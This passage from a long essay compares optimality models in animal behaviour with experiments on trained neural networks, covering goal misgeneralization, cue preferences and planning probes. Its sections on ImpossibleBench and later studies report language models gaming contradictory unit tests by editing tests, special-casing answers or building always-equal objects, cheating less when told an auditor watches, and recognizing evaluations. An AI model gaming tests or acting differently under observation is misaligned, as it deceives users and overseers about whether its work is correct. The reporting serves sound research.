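In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this style of reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left where arches meet beneath a dome. Those in St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit them beautifully, but nobody put the spaces there for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that many animal traits are similar by-products, and that biologists rarely consider this possibility. They also argued that when one adaptive story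 fails, biologists try another, and when they run out, they assume that a good one is still to be found, so no observation could count against adaptation.

John Maynard Smith had already given the main reply in 1978, and he restated it with Parker in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (1990). They argue that biologists who test an optimality model are assuming that animals are optimal, not testing it. The assumption lets them derive predictions from more specific hypotheses about the currency, the available options and the constraints, so a wrong prediction means that one of those hypotheses is wrong. For example, the flies' copulation times revealed a mistake about where the sperm goes, which a biologist who had given up on optimality at the first wrong prediction would probably have missed.

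This is a fair account of how the models are useful, but their defenders do not always accept that if optimality is an assumption, a good fit cannot confirm it. A biologist who treats every failure as a mistake about constraints can't then cite the successes as evidence that natural selection produces optimal behaviour.

### Counting the successes and failures

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, wanted to make the assumption of optimality testable. They distinguish three claims about a trait. The weakest is that natural selection played some role in its evolution, which they think is true of most traits. A stronger claim is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection alone is enough to explain the trait, and that the trait is the best of the locally available alternatives. The second claim can be true when the third is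 false. Suppose the best version of a trait appears only in animals that carry two different copies of a gene. Some of their offspring inherit two identical copies, so the population can never consist entirely of animals with the best version. Selection is important here, but the trait is not optimal. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the view that the strongest claim holds for most traits above the molecular level.

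They propose to test it one trait at a time. The model's predictions must match the data within ordinary sampling error, and not just get the direction of an effect right. They show why with one data set on brood sex ratios in a parasitic wasp. One book said that the predictions were met "with incredible precision", another pointed to the close fit, and a third writer saw a great deal of scatter. None had said in advance what would count as a bad fit.

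Individuals also have to fit the model equally well. If a model predicts that 40 per cent of nesting decisions will be of one kind, a population matches it whether every animal makes that decision 40 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the animals always make it and the rest never do. Only the first case shows that each animal behaves as the model predicts. Individuals can differ if the model predicts the differences, as the dung fly model does for males of different sizes.

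Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. One, by Jane Brockmann and colleagues, concerned the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female can dig her own burrow or enter one that another female has dug, and she makes about a dozen such decisions in her life. In New Hampshire the mixture of digging and entering closely matched the model's prediction, and the wasps did not differ significantly from one another. Orzack and Sober concluded that the wasps' nesting behaviour there was optimal, but the same model failed in Michigan.

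The other set covered the sex ratios produced by 12 strains of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Most strains shifted their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but the ratios did not match the predicted values and the strains differed from one another. They concluded that selection was important here but that the behaviour was not optimal. They suggested that 40 or 50 studies of this quality might settle the general question, and that 45 successes in 50 would establish adaptationism.

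Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that Orzack and Sober's test favours adaptationism. A model that contains only natural selection can fit the data even if other forces helped to produce the trait, and biologists using the test would then wrongly credit selection alone. Orzack and Sober concede part of this in their paper. They cite a case in which models with and without selection predict exactly the same distribution, and say that biologists then need more data.

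Small samples have the same effect, as they also acknowledge. A wasp that makes 12 decisions and enters an existing burrow 40 per cent of the time on average has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Two wasps whose true tendencies differ by 20 points would therefore be very hard to tell apart, so the lack of detected differences among the New Hampshire wasps is weaker evidence of uniformity than it seems. In such a tally, I would trust the models' failures more than their successes. But each failure shows only that one model is wrong, and Maynard Smith's reply applies to every one of them.

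### Why a good fit leaves the mechanism open

Even if the New Hampshire wasps behave optimally, we can infer little from that about how they choose. In models of this type, digging and entering must be equally successful for a mixture of the two to be stable. A wasp that compared them would then have no reason to prefer either, so her comparison could not keep the mixture at the right proportions. An inherited tendency to enter a certain share of the time would keep it there without any comparison.

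When the options are not equally good, simple rules of thumb can still do nearly as well as the optimal policy, as Anthony Janetos and Blaine Cole argued in 1981 in *Imperfectly optimal animals*. Rands (2011), in *Approximating Optimal Behavioural Strategies Down to Rules-of-Thumb*, started from a computed solution to a game between two animals that forage together, then simulated pairs that followed a much simpler rule fitted to that solution. The simulation results partly matched the computed solution. They differed most when one animal gained and lost energy at different rates from the other, so mismatched pairs are the most useful for telling the rule from the optimal strategy.

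Payoffs that are nearly equal are very hard to tell apart in the field. Suppose an optimal forager brings in 100 units of energy a day on average and a rule-follower brings in 98, and that both vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 30. If a biologist records 30 days for each, the standard error of the difference is

30 × √(2/30) ≈ 7.7

The true gap of 2 units is about a quarter of that, so the rule-follower will come out ahead in about 40 per cent of such studies. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the biologist would need about 3,500 days for each forager. If the gap were 20 units, 35 days would be enough.

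Natural selection may still respond to the smaller gap, even though no realistic field study could identify the better forager. Orzack and Sober use the standard result that chance outweighs selection when 2*Ns* is far below 1, where *N* is the effective population size and *s* the disadvantage in fitness. If 2 per cent less food meant 2 per cent fewer offspring, an effective population of 1,000 would give 2*Ns* = 40, so selection could favour the better forager.

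Experimenters therefore need conditions in which the rule does much worse than the optimum. The table uses the dung fly formula to compare the best copulation time with a rule of always stopping at 36 minutes.

| Searching and guarding per female | Best copulation time | Loss from always stopping at 36 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 min | 61 min | 5.3% |
| 155 min | 42 min | 0.6% |
| 60 min | 31 min | 0.8% |
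| 20 min | 20 min | 10% |

Between 60 and 155 minutes, the rule is almost as good as the optimum. Guarding takes about 16 minutes, so an experimenter could get close to the conditions in the bottom row by offering each male a new female soon after he finished with the last. The 16-minute difference in copulation time would be much easier to measure than the 10 per cent loss of eggs. The sessions would have to be short, because running low on sperm might also change a male's behaviour. A male who cut his copulations to 20 minutes would not be following the fixed rule, but he could be following another, such as stopping sooner after a short search.

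### Modelling the evolution of the rule

John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed in 2009 that biologists should study how natural selection shapes the mechanisms that produce behaviour, instead of asking only which behaviour is best. Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau made a similar case in 2013 against what they called the behavioural gambit, the assumption that biologists can safely ignore the mechanism. *The unrealistic assumptions of biology* (Jason Collins, 2014) quotes a passage from a book by Gigerenzer that describes one difficulty with that assumption. Biologists calculate the best policy for a simplified model world, and that policy may not be a good one in the real world.

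Anyone modelling how a rule evolved still has to choose which rules to consider. *Bayes' rule and bias roles in the evolution of decision making* (Castellano, 2014) contrasts two ways of choosing. A modeller can propose a plausible rule and ask how selection would tune it, or can work out the ideal calculation and look for a simple approximation. Castellano takes the second approach to a female who judges a male from a series of unreliable impressions. Ideally, after each impression she would calculate how many times more likely it is if the male is better than average than if he is worse, and add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. She would accept him when the total rose past one threshold and reject him when it fell past another. Castellano shows that when her impressions are very unreliable, she can get nearly the same total by adding up how far each impression lies above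 or below the average male, weighted by how accurate her impressions are. The approximation gets worse as her impressions get more accurate, so a difference between the rule and the ideal should be easier to detect when they are accurate.

A rule may also go wrong because the environment changes in a different pattern from the one under which the rule evolved. Fawcett and colleagues describe how this could produce what looks like misplaced optimism about predators. Suppose an animal has to survive 20 days before it can breed. It can be bold, or it can be cautious and risk going hungry. When predators are scarce, a bold animal has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each day and a cautious one has a 97 per cent chance. When predators are common, the chances are 50 per cent for the bold animal and 60 per cent for the cautious one. The two conditions are equally likely.

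If the number of predators changes at random from day to day, caution is better, because cautious animals have an average daily survival of 78.5 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for bold ones. If the number stays the same for all 20 days, boldness is better. Almost every animal dies when predators are common, whatever it does, so its behaviour matters only when they are scarce. When predators are scarce, 82 per cent of bold animals survive the 20 days, compared with 54 per cent of cautious ones.

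Boldness that evolved where predator numbers persist should therefore do badly where they change daily. An animal moved from the first environment to the second should become cautious if it can learn the pattern of change, but not if its boldness is fixed and inherited. The model predicts how and where the behavior will fail, which an ordinary optimality model of either environment would not do.

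Other predictions of this kind are harder to assess. Honeybees trained on a 50 per cent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 per cent source than bees that have fed only on 20 per cent. Fawcett and colleagues argue that this makes sense where past conditions carry information about how conditions will change, and that the usual laboratory procedure removes this information. Experimenters have also found the effect in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. The explanation would gain support if the animals that show the effect came from environments where past conditions are informative in this way, but the differences between animals might instead come from how their nervous systems work.

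Gould and Lewontin's complaint also applies to this method. Fawcett and colleagues recommend starting from a puzzling bias and adding just enough realism to the model to make the bias advantageous, which a determined modeller could probably do for almost any bias. They accept that one adaptive explanation does not exclude others, and they ask modellers to predict which species should show the bias most strongly, and in which circumstances.

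They also suggest evolving the rules in laboratory populations of fruit flies, nematodes or other animals with short generations. An experimenter could keep some populations in conditions that persist and others in conditions that change at random, then swap the populations after many generations and see whether each makes the mistakes its history predicts. The experimenter would know exactly which conditions had shaped the rule, whereas biologists studying a wild bird have to infer them from where it lives now.

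## Trained AI systems when the training cue is separated from the goal

Experimenters can choose the conditions that shape an artificial neural network's behaviour, as they can with flies bred in a laboratory. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm changes these numbers so that actions followed by reward become more likely. If the reward is always in the same place, a network that heads for that place gets the same reward as one that heads for the reward itself, so training can't favour either.

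A trained network may follow any cue that accompanied reward in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version of this claim. Two goals are ambiguous in training if the same policies are optimal for both. Suppose this holds, but in some new situation every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly by the first. Training on the first goal may then produce an agent that pursues the second. The proof assumes that training can produce any capable agent that does well in the training situations, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

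### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the round and gives 10 points, the only points available. The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the player's reach.

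The network still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, much as Perdeck's young starlings kept to their usual bearing when released in Switzerland. The coin had a slight effect, since the network missed it less often than a player who couldn't see it would have.

Running to the end is consistent with at least two goals, reaching the wall and going right. To tell them apart, the researchers made a wall that the player could walk through.

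| What the network heads for | Coin at the far right | Coin moved | Wall the player can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Reaches the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| The end wall | Reaches the coin | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Whatever is further right | Reaches the coin | Runs to the end | Runs through the wall |

The player reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The same network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses these estimates to adjust the part of the network that chooses actions. But the estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A player that chose actions by comparing these estimates would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it, so the result is evidence against that form of optimization.

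When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network missed it far less often. The difference in reward that produced this change was small. If a player that always runs right hits the coin by accident in half of the altered levels, it averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9 points, compared with 10 for a player that goes to the coin.

In a second game, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. These mice still relied on location unless the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner usually brings a mouse close to the cheese anyway.

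The third game rewarded the player for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the network still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had.

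### Losing a skill or pursuing something else

Langosco and colleagues call these failures goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. An agent can also fail because it loses its skills and, for example, gets stuck or runs into enemies. The researchers consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

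Both failures lower the reward, so experimenters need a second measurement to tell them apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests agents in levels where the intended and substitute goals call for the same behaviour. It also scores them on the substitute goal, but never uses that score in training. In its version of the key game, agents could reach at most three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on keys.

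Langosco and colleagues also proposed a mathematical test that compares two probabilities for the path an agent takes. The first is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would take that path, averaged over possible goals. The second is the probability that a "device", a fixed rule without a goal, would take it, averaged over possible rules. If the first is higher and the reward is low, the agent has the wrong goal. On a simulated grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading straight to the goal's old position came from an agent rather than a device, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.

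But the devices in this comparison could detect only the type of square in front of them, while the agents knew their row and column. A rule such as "go up to row 3, then left to column 5" does not compare outcomes, yet the test would probably classify it as an agent. The test therefore supports only the claim that the network behaves as if it were an agent. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without any internal optimization process and that their work does not demonstrate one.

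### Consistent preferences that nobody trained

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of choice on a much larger scale. They trained 108 networks to reach objects that each had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some networks trained on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each network on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes, using 100 mazes for each pair.

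To find out whether a network's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*)))

If a network chooses object A over object B 73 per cent of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 73 per cent of the time, A's score is 2 higher than C's, so the network should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Training had not required the networks to rank objects, but when Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs.

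These results fit the idea that each network assigns every object an absolute utility. They also fit the idea that each network simply responds more strongly to some shapes, like the bird that always takes the reddest berry. The networks never chose among three objects, so the experiment could not show whether a decoy would change their preferences.

These networks followed shape more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow line. Which cue a network follows may therefore depend on the objects and on how the network learned about them. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, the networks valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have. So a network's behaviour in its latest training environment can be a poor predictor of which cue it will follow elsewhere.

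### What a forced choice between cues measures

Researchers have argued over a similar choice between cues in networks that recognize photographs. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly named the object that matched the shape, while many standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, more often named the one that matched the texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

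Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which made it more prominent than the shape. The texture also included colours and small pieces of outline. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes of the objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

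Burgert and colleagues also object that the forced choice measures which cue has more influence when the two conflict, but not whether the network depends on that cue. Suppose two networks each add up points from shape and texture, and recognize an object when the total is at least 3. Network 1 gets 5 points from shape and 4 from texture, and network 2 gets 5 from shape and none from texture. When the cues conflict, both networks choose the object with the matching shape. If an experimenter removes the shape, network 1 still recognizes the object by its texture, but network 2 doesn't.

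To measure how much people and networks depend on each visual cue, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time. They cut each image into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the local shape too. They smoothed images to reduce texture, and they removed colour. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

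| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Their comparison between cues is not fully secure, because by their own measures smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger way of reducing texture might have lowered accuracy further. Comparing different observers on the same alteration avoids this problem. After smoothing, the network with basic training lost 20 per cent of its accuracy and people lost 2 per cent, so the network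 depended on texture more than people did. This dependence isn't a fixed property of the network's design, because it changed between basic and modern training.

The same reasoning applies to the yellow line. The network's preference for the yellow gem shows that colour outweighed shape, but not that the network needed the colour. An experimenter could test that by putting only a red line in the maze and seeing whether the network still goes to it.

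### Tests that contradict the request

Language models now write a great deal of software. Programmers check code with unit tests, which run it and compare its output with the expected result. Passing these tests is normally a good cue that the code does what someone asked for. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated this cue from the goal by changing the tests to contradict the written specification. If the specification requires a function to turn 2 into 4, for example, an altered test might expect 5. Other tasks included both the original and the altered test, so no honest program could pass.

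The researchers altered the tests for 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software so that a model could pass only by violating the specification. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. They counted every pass as cheating. In software repairs with contradictory pairs of tests, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. With a single altered test, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time in the software repairs but only 2.9 per cent in the short problems.

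Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often it had run and gave a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any text. The models were flexible in how they passed the tests, even though passing no longer fulfilled the request. A subject can plan how to pursue a cue, so pursuing the wrong one is not evidence that it follows a simple rule.

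The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Giving models a way to flag the task for a human reduced GPT-5's rate on the software repairs from 54 to 9 per cent, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but worsened performance on ordinary tasks. A model that can't see the tests has little opportunity to cheat, so a low rate in that case reveals little about what it would follow if it could see them.

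### Models of 2026

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Every model attempted each task six times, with different combinations of pressure and oversight. The researchers asked for code that followed the specification, but also told the models that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

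| Model | Cheated, of 120 attempts | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

The zeros for the Claude models come from 20 very small tasks. ImpossibleBench found much more cheating in large repairs than in short problems, so the zeros do not show how the same models would behave in larger projects.

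In 97 per cent of the attempts that involved cheating, the model recognized in its written reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted. Unlike the wasp misled by fir cones, these models had evidence that the cue was false and still followed it.

It is less clear that the models in Ozer and Nti's first experiment were following the wrong goal. The instructions presented the tests as official, so a model could reasonably have thought that passing them mattered most. When Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven cheated in 280 further attempts. The first experiment therefore measured how models resolve an ambiguous request, and is weaker evidence of what they do when the request is clear. ImpossibleBench's strict instructions were clearer, but GPT-5 still cheated in more than half of the software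 repairs with contradictory tests. The two studies used different models and tasks of different sizes, so their results don't show which of these differences matters.

A model's statements about shortcuts poorly predicted its behavior. In a separate set of 200 hypothetical dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, look for the same problem without contradictory tests. They give a programming agent one set of tests and withhold a second set that combines the same features in realistic ways. An agent that follows the specification should pass both. The leading agents passed essentially all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. A gap could also mean that an agent was trying to meet the specification but lacked the skill to make the features work together. Contradictory tests avoid this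 ambiguity because even a perfectly skilled agent can't satisfy both the test and the specification.

### Models that recognize a test

A contradictory test is unusual in ordinary work, so a model that encounters one might infer that someone is evaluating it. It could then behave better than usual because it is being observed, or worse because a simulated action harms nobody. Either way, the experiment would not show how the model behaves in normal use.

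Models sometimes write that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In that report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some kinds of run. The paper also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a formal assessment of one leading model because the model expressed this awareness so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

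These rates are probably underestimates, because a model may recognize a test without writing about it. Li and colleagues instead asked 12 models whether 746 transcripts came from tests or from real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

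Asking models directly may overestimate how often they notice a test unprompted, and it assumes that they answer honestly. A model could also score well partly by using writing style as a cue. About 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the replies, and every model tested rated replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

A model that recognizes a test may not change its behaviour because of it. Ozer and Nti's experiment gives some evidence, because half of the attempts included a notice that a human auditor would review every change. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the notice and 26 of 60 with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97 to 75 per cent. The rates for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini hardly changed. These comparisons were not part of the registered plan, but they suggest that signs of oversight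 affect some models much more than others. They do not show what happens when a model merely suspects a test.

To test whether cheating depends on a task looking like a test, an experimenter could hide the same contradiction in two sets of tasks, one resembling a test and the other resembling ordinary work, and compare the cheating rates. The ordinary-looking tasks are hard to make convincing. OpenAI researchers have proposed starting from real conversations and having the model under test rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues tried this, replacing up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, but the models' ratings still depended on which model had written the original. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the model under test, which is hard to do before a new model has any users.

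## Testing trained networks for planning and internal models

A network trained with a model-free method can still behave like a planner. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and colleagues (2018) used such a method to train a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so can remember earlier events. After training on the two-step task, the network tended to switch its first choice when a rare transition had led to a coin, as a planner would.

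In their version, each first choice led to its usual screen 80 per cent of the time. One screen paid out on 90 per cent of visits and the other on 10 per cent, and these odds had a 2.5 per cent chance of swapping before each trial. The network had 48 recurrent units and received its previous action and reward as inputs. After 10,000 sessions of 100 trials, the researchers froze its connections and tested it on 300 more sessions. The network still adjusted its choices to the latest coins, so its activity must have carried information from one trial to the next.

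Training had therefore built a second, much faster way of learning inside the network. A model-free algorithm strengthens whatever raises reward, which can include a way of processing information. Here the better first choice is rewarded 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent of the time, and the worse one 26 per cent, so taking the transitions into account helps. In Daw's original task, planning brought no extra reward. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, explains that the researchers modified the task to make planning more useful.

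Researchers therefore cannot infer from planner-like behavior that the training method used a model of the task, or from model-free training that the network cannot plan. Wang and colleagues suggest that brains may work similarly, with dopamine driving model-free learning that trains the prefrontal cortex to carry out its own form of learning.

It is less clear that this network planned. The transitions never changed, so it could have tracked which screen was good and given a fixed response to each case, the rule that Akam and colleagues warned about. Suppose it starts by giving each screen a 50 per cent chance of being the good one. A coin on screen X raises the probability for X to 90 per cent, or 88 per cent after allowing for a swap. A miss on X in the next trial lowers it to 45 per cent. The network could choose A whenever this probability is above half and B otherwise, without predicting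 where either leads.

The network's choices, like those of rats on the same task, depended on several past trials, which counts against a rule that uses only the last trial. Wang and colleagues also found that the network's prediction errors, the differences between expected and received reward, almost perfectly matched those of a simulated planner. But their planner kept a running estimate of which screen was good, and a network with the same estimate and two fixed responses would probably have matched it just as well.

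In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained networks on the task and fitted several kinds of model to their choices. Planning models and models that track the good screen fitted best overall, but only the tracking models matched the networks' choice probabilities trial by trial. Longer training brought the networks closer to the tracking rule. The conference abstract gives no figures, but the result suggests that the planner's signature in such networks can come from a well-practised rule.

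Small networks can also help describe a subject's strategy. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks of a few units to the choices of animals and people, then examined how the networks' activity changed after each outcome. For four rats on a two-step task, a network with two units predicted choices about as well as larger networks and better than the standard models. This suggests that the rats kept track of little from trial to trial. It does not show how they computed what they tracked, because a planner and a rule could both keep the same two running totals.

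### Taxi routes with forced detours

A planner needs an internal model of what leads to what. One way to test a network for such a model is to force it off familiar paths. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through New York. The networks almost always proposed turns that the streets allowed. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's turn with another permitted one, picked at random. The table gives the share of journeys that the networks still completed correctly.

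| Routes used in training | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

If a journey has 30 turns and each has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, 74 per cent of journeys will have no detours. At a 10 per cent chance, only 4 per cent will have none. The network trained on shortest routes completed 69 per cent of journeys at the lower rate and 8 per cent at the higher. If typical journeys were about this long, a single detour was usually enough to make it fail, whereas a driver with a map would work out a new route.

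Without detours, the two networks were indistinguishable. The one trained on random walks had encountered the kinds of places where a detour might leave it, which a network trained only on efficient routes would seldom visit. But when the researchers replaced random detours with the permitted turn that this network rated least likely, its success with detours at 75 per cent of turns fell from 74 to 51 per cent. Its success with random detours does not show that it planned with a map, since it might have learned a good response to almost every situation.

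In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues studied the same question in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets. The law implied by its answers made no physical sense and varied with the sample of solar systems. This suggests the network had learned regularities in the paths rather than the law of gravity that produces them. The test is not conclusive, because the network might have represented the law in a form that the extra training did not use.

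### Foragers that return to food

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied recurrent networks much as a biologist studies foraging animals. They used model-free training to teach the networks to survive in a simulated arena of 96 × 96 squares, of which an agent could see only 9 × 11 at a time. The agents had to find cows to eat, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. They earned reward for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half. Each arena had a new layout.

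The agents explored in widening loops, then began to go straight back to places where they had found food. They preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, eaten fewer meals and met fewer predators. A planner might have these preferences, but so might an agent following a rule that adds up cues, as reed warblers seem to do with open mouths and begging calls.

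The researchers therefore looked for forecasts in the networks' activity. From that activity, a simple statistical model could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline derived from how far agents usually move. The agents ate about once every 95 steps, so this is roughly the time between meals.

An agent's future position can be predictable without a plan, though. If agents far from their starting point usually turn back, their present position indicates where they are likely to go. The forecasts also depended on an extra objective that trained the networks to output their own position. Without it, the forecasts were no better than the baseline, and the agents did worse in large arenas. Nobody programmed a map, but reward alone did not produce the ability. To show that an agent uses the forecast, an experimenter would have to change the network's activity and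 see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

### Changing a plan in a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made such a change in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck. The network was trained for 250 million steps with a model-free method and does three rounds of computation before each move. Earlier work had found that such networks solve more puzzles when made to wait before moving. This looks like planning, but could also come from complicated rules that take time to run.

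The researchers first looked for a plan. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The network has 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers. To predict the answers from these numbers, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained to extract one fact from a network's activity. It did much better than a similar probe given only the board, so the network must have worked out much of the information itself.

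Together, the answers form a route across the board. In some examples, the network extended one route from a box and another from a target until they met. In others, it started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately. The network also began to benefit from waiting at about the point in training when its plans became readable.

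To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the player then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

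| Layer changed | Player's route: real patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: real patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also often made the network take the long route, so merely disturbing it can have this effect, though their success varied greatly from one set to the next. The real patterns worked much more often, especially in the third layer. The researchers indicated the direction only at the start of the long route, and the network completed the rest.

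This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone because the moves changed when only the forecast changed and the board stayed the same. If an experimenter blocks a path with a wall, a planner and a rule that maps boards to moves could both produce different moves. But such a rule can work without a record of which way a box will leave a square many moves later, so altering that record should not redirect the player.

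There is weaker evidence that the network evaluates its plans, as internal optimization requires, because this evidence consists of examples. The network could take the shorter route without comparing route lengths, since a search that spreads outwards from a box and a target would normally connect the shorter route first.

With this method, researchers also find only what they think to look for. Sokoban is a favourable case because this network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so a plan is easy to locate. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

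### Rhymes and routes in language models

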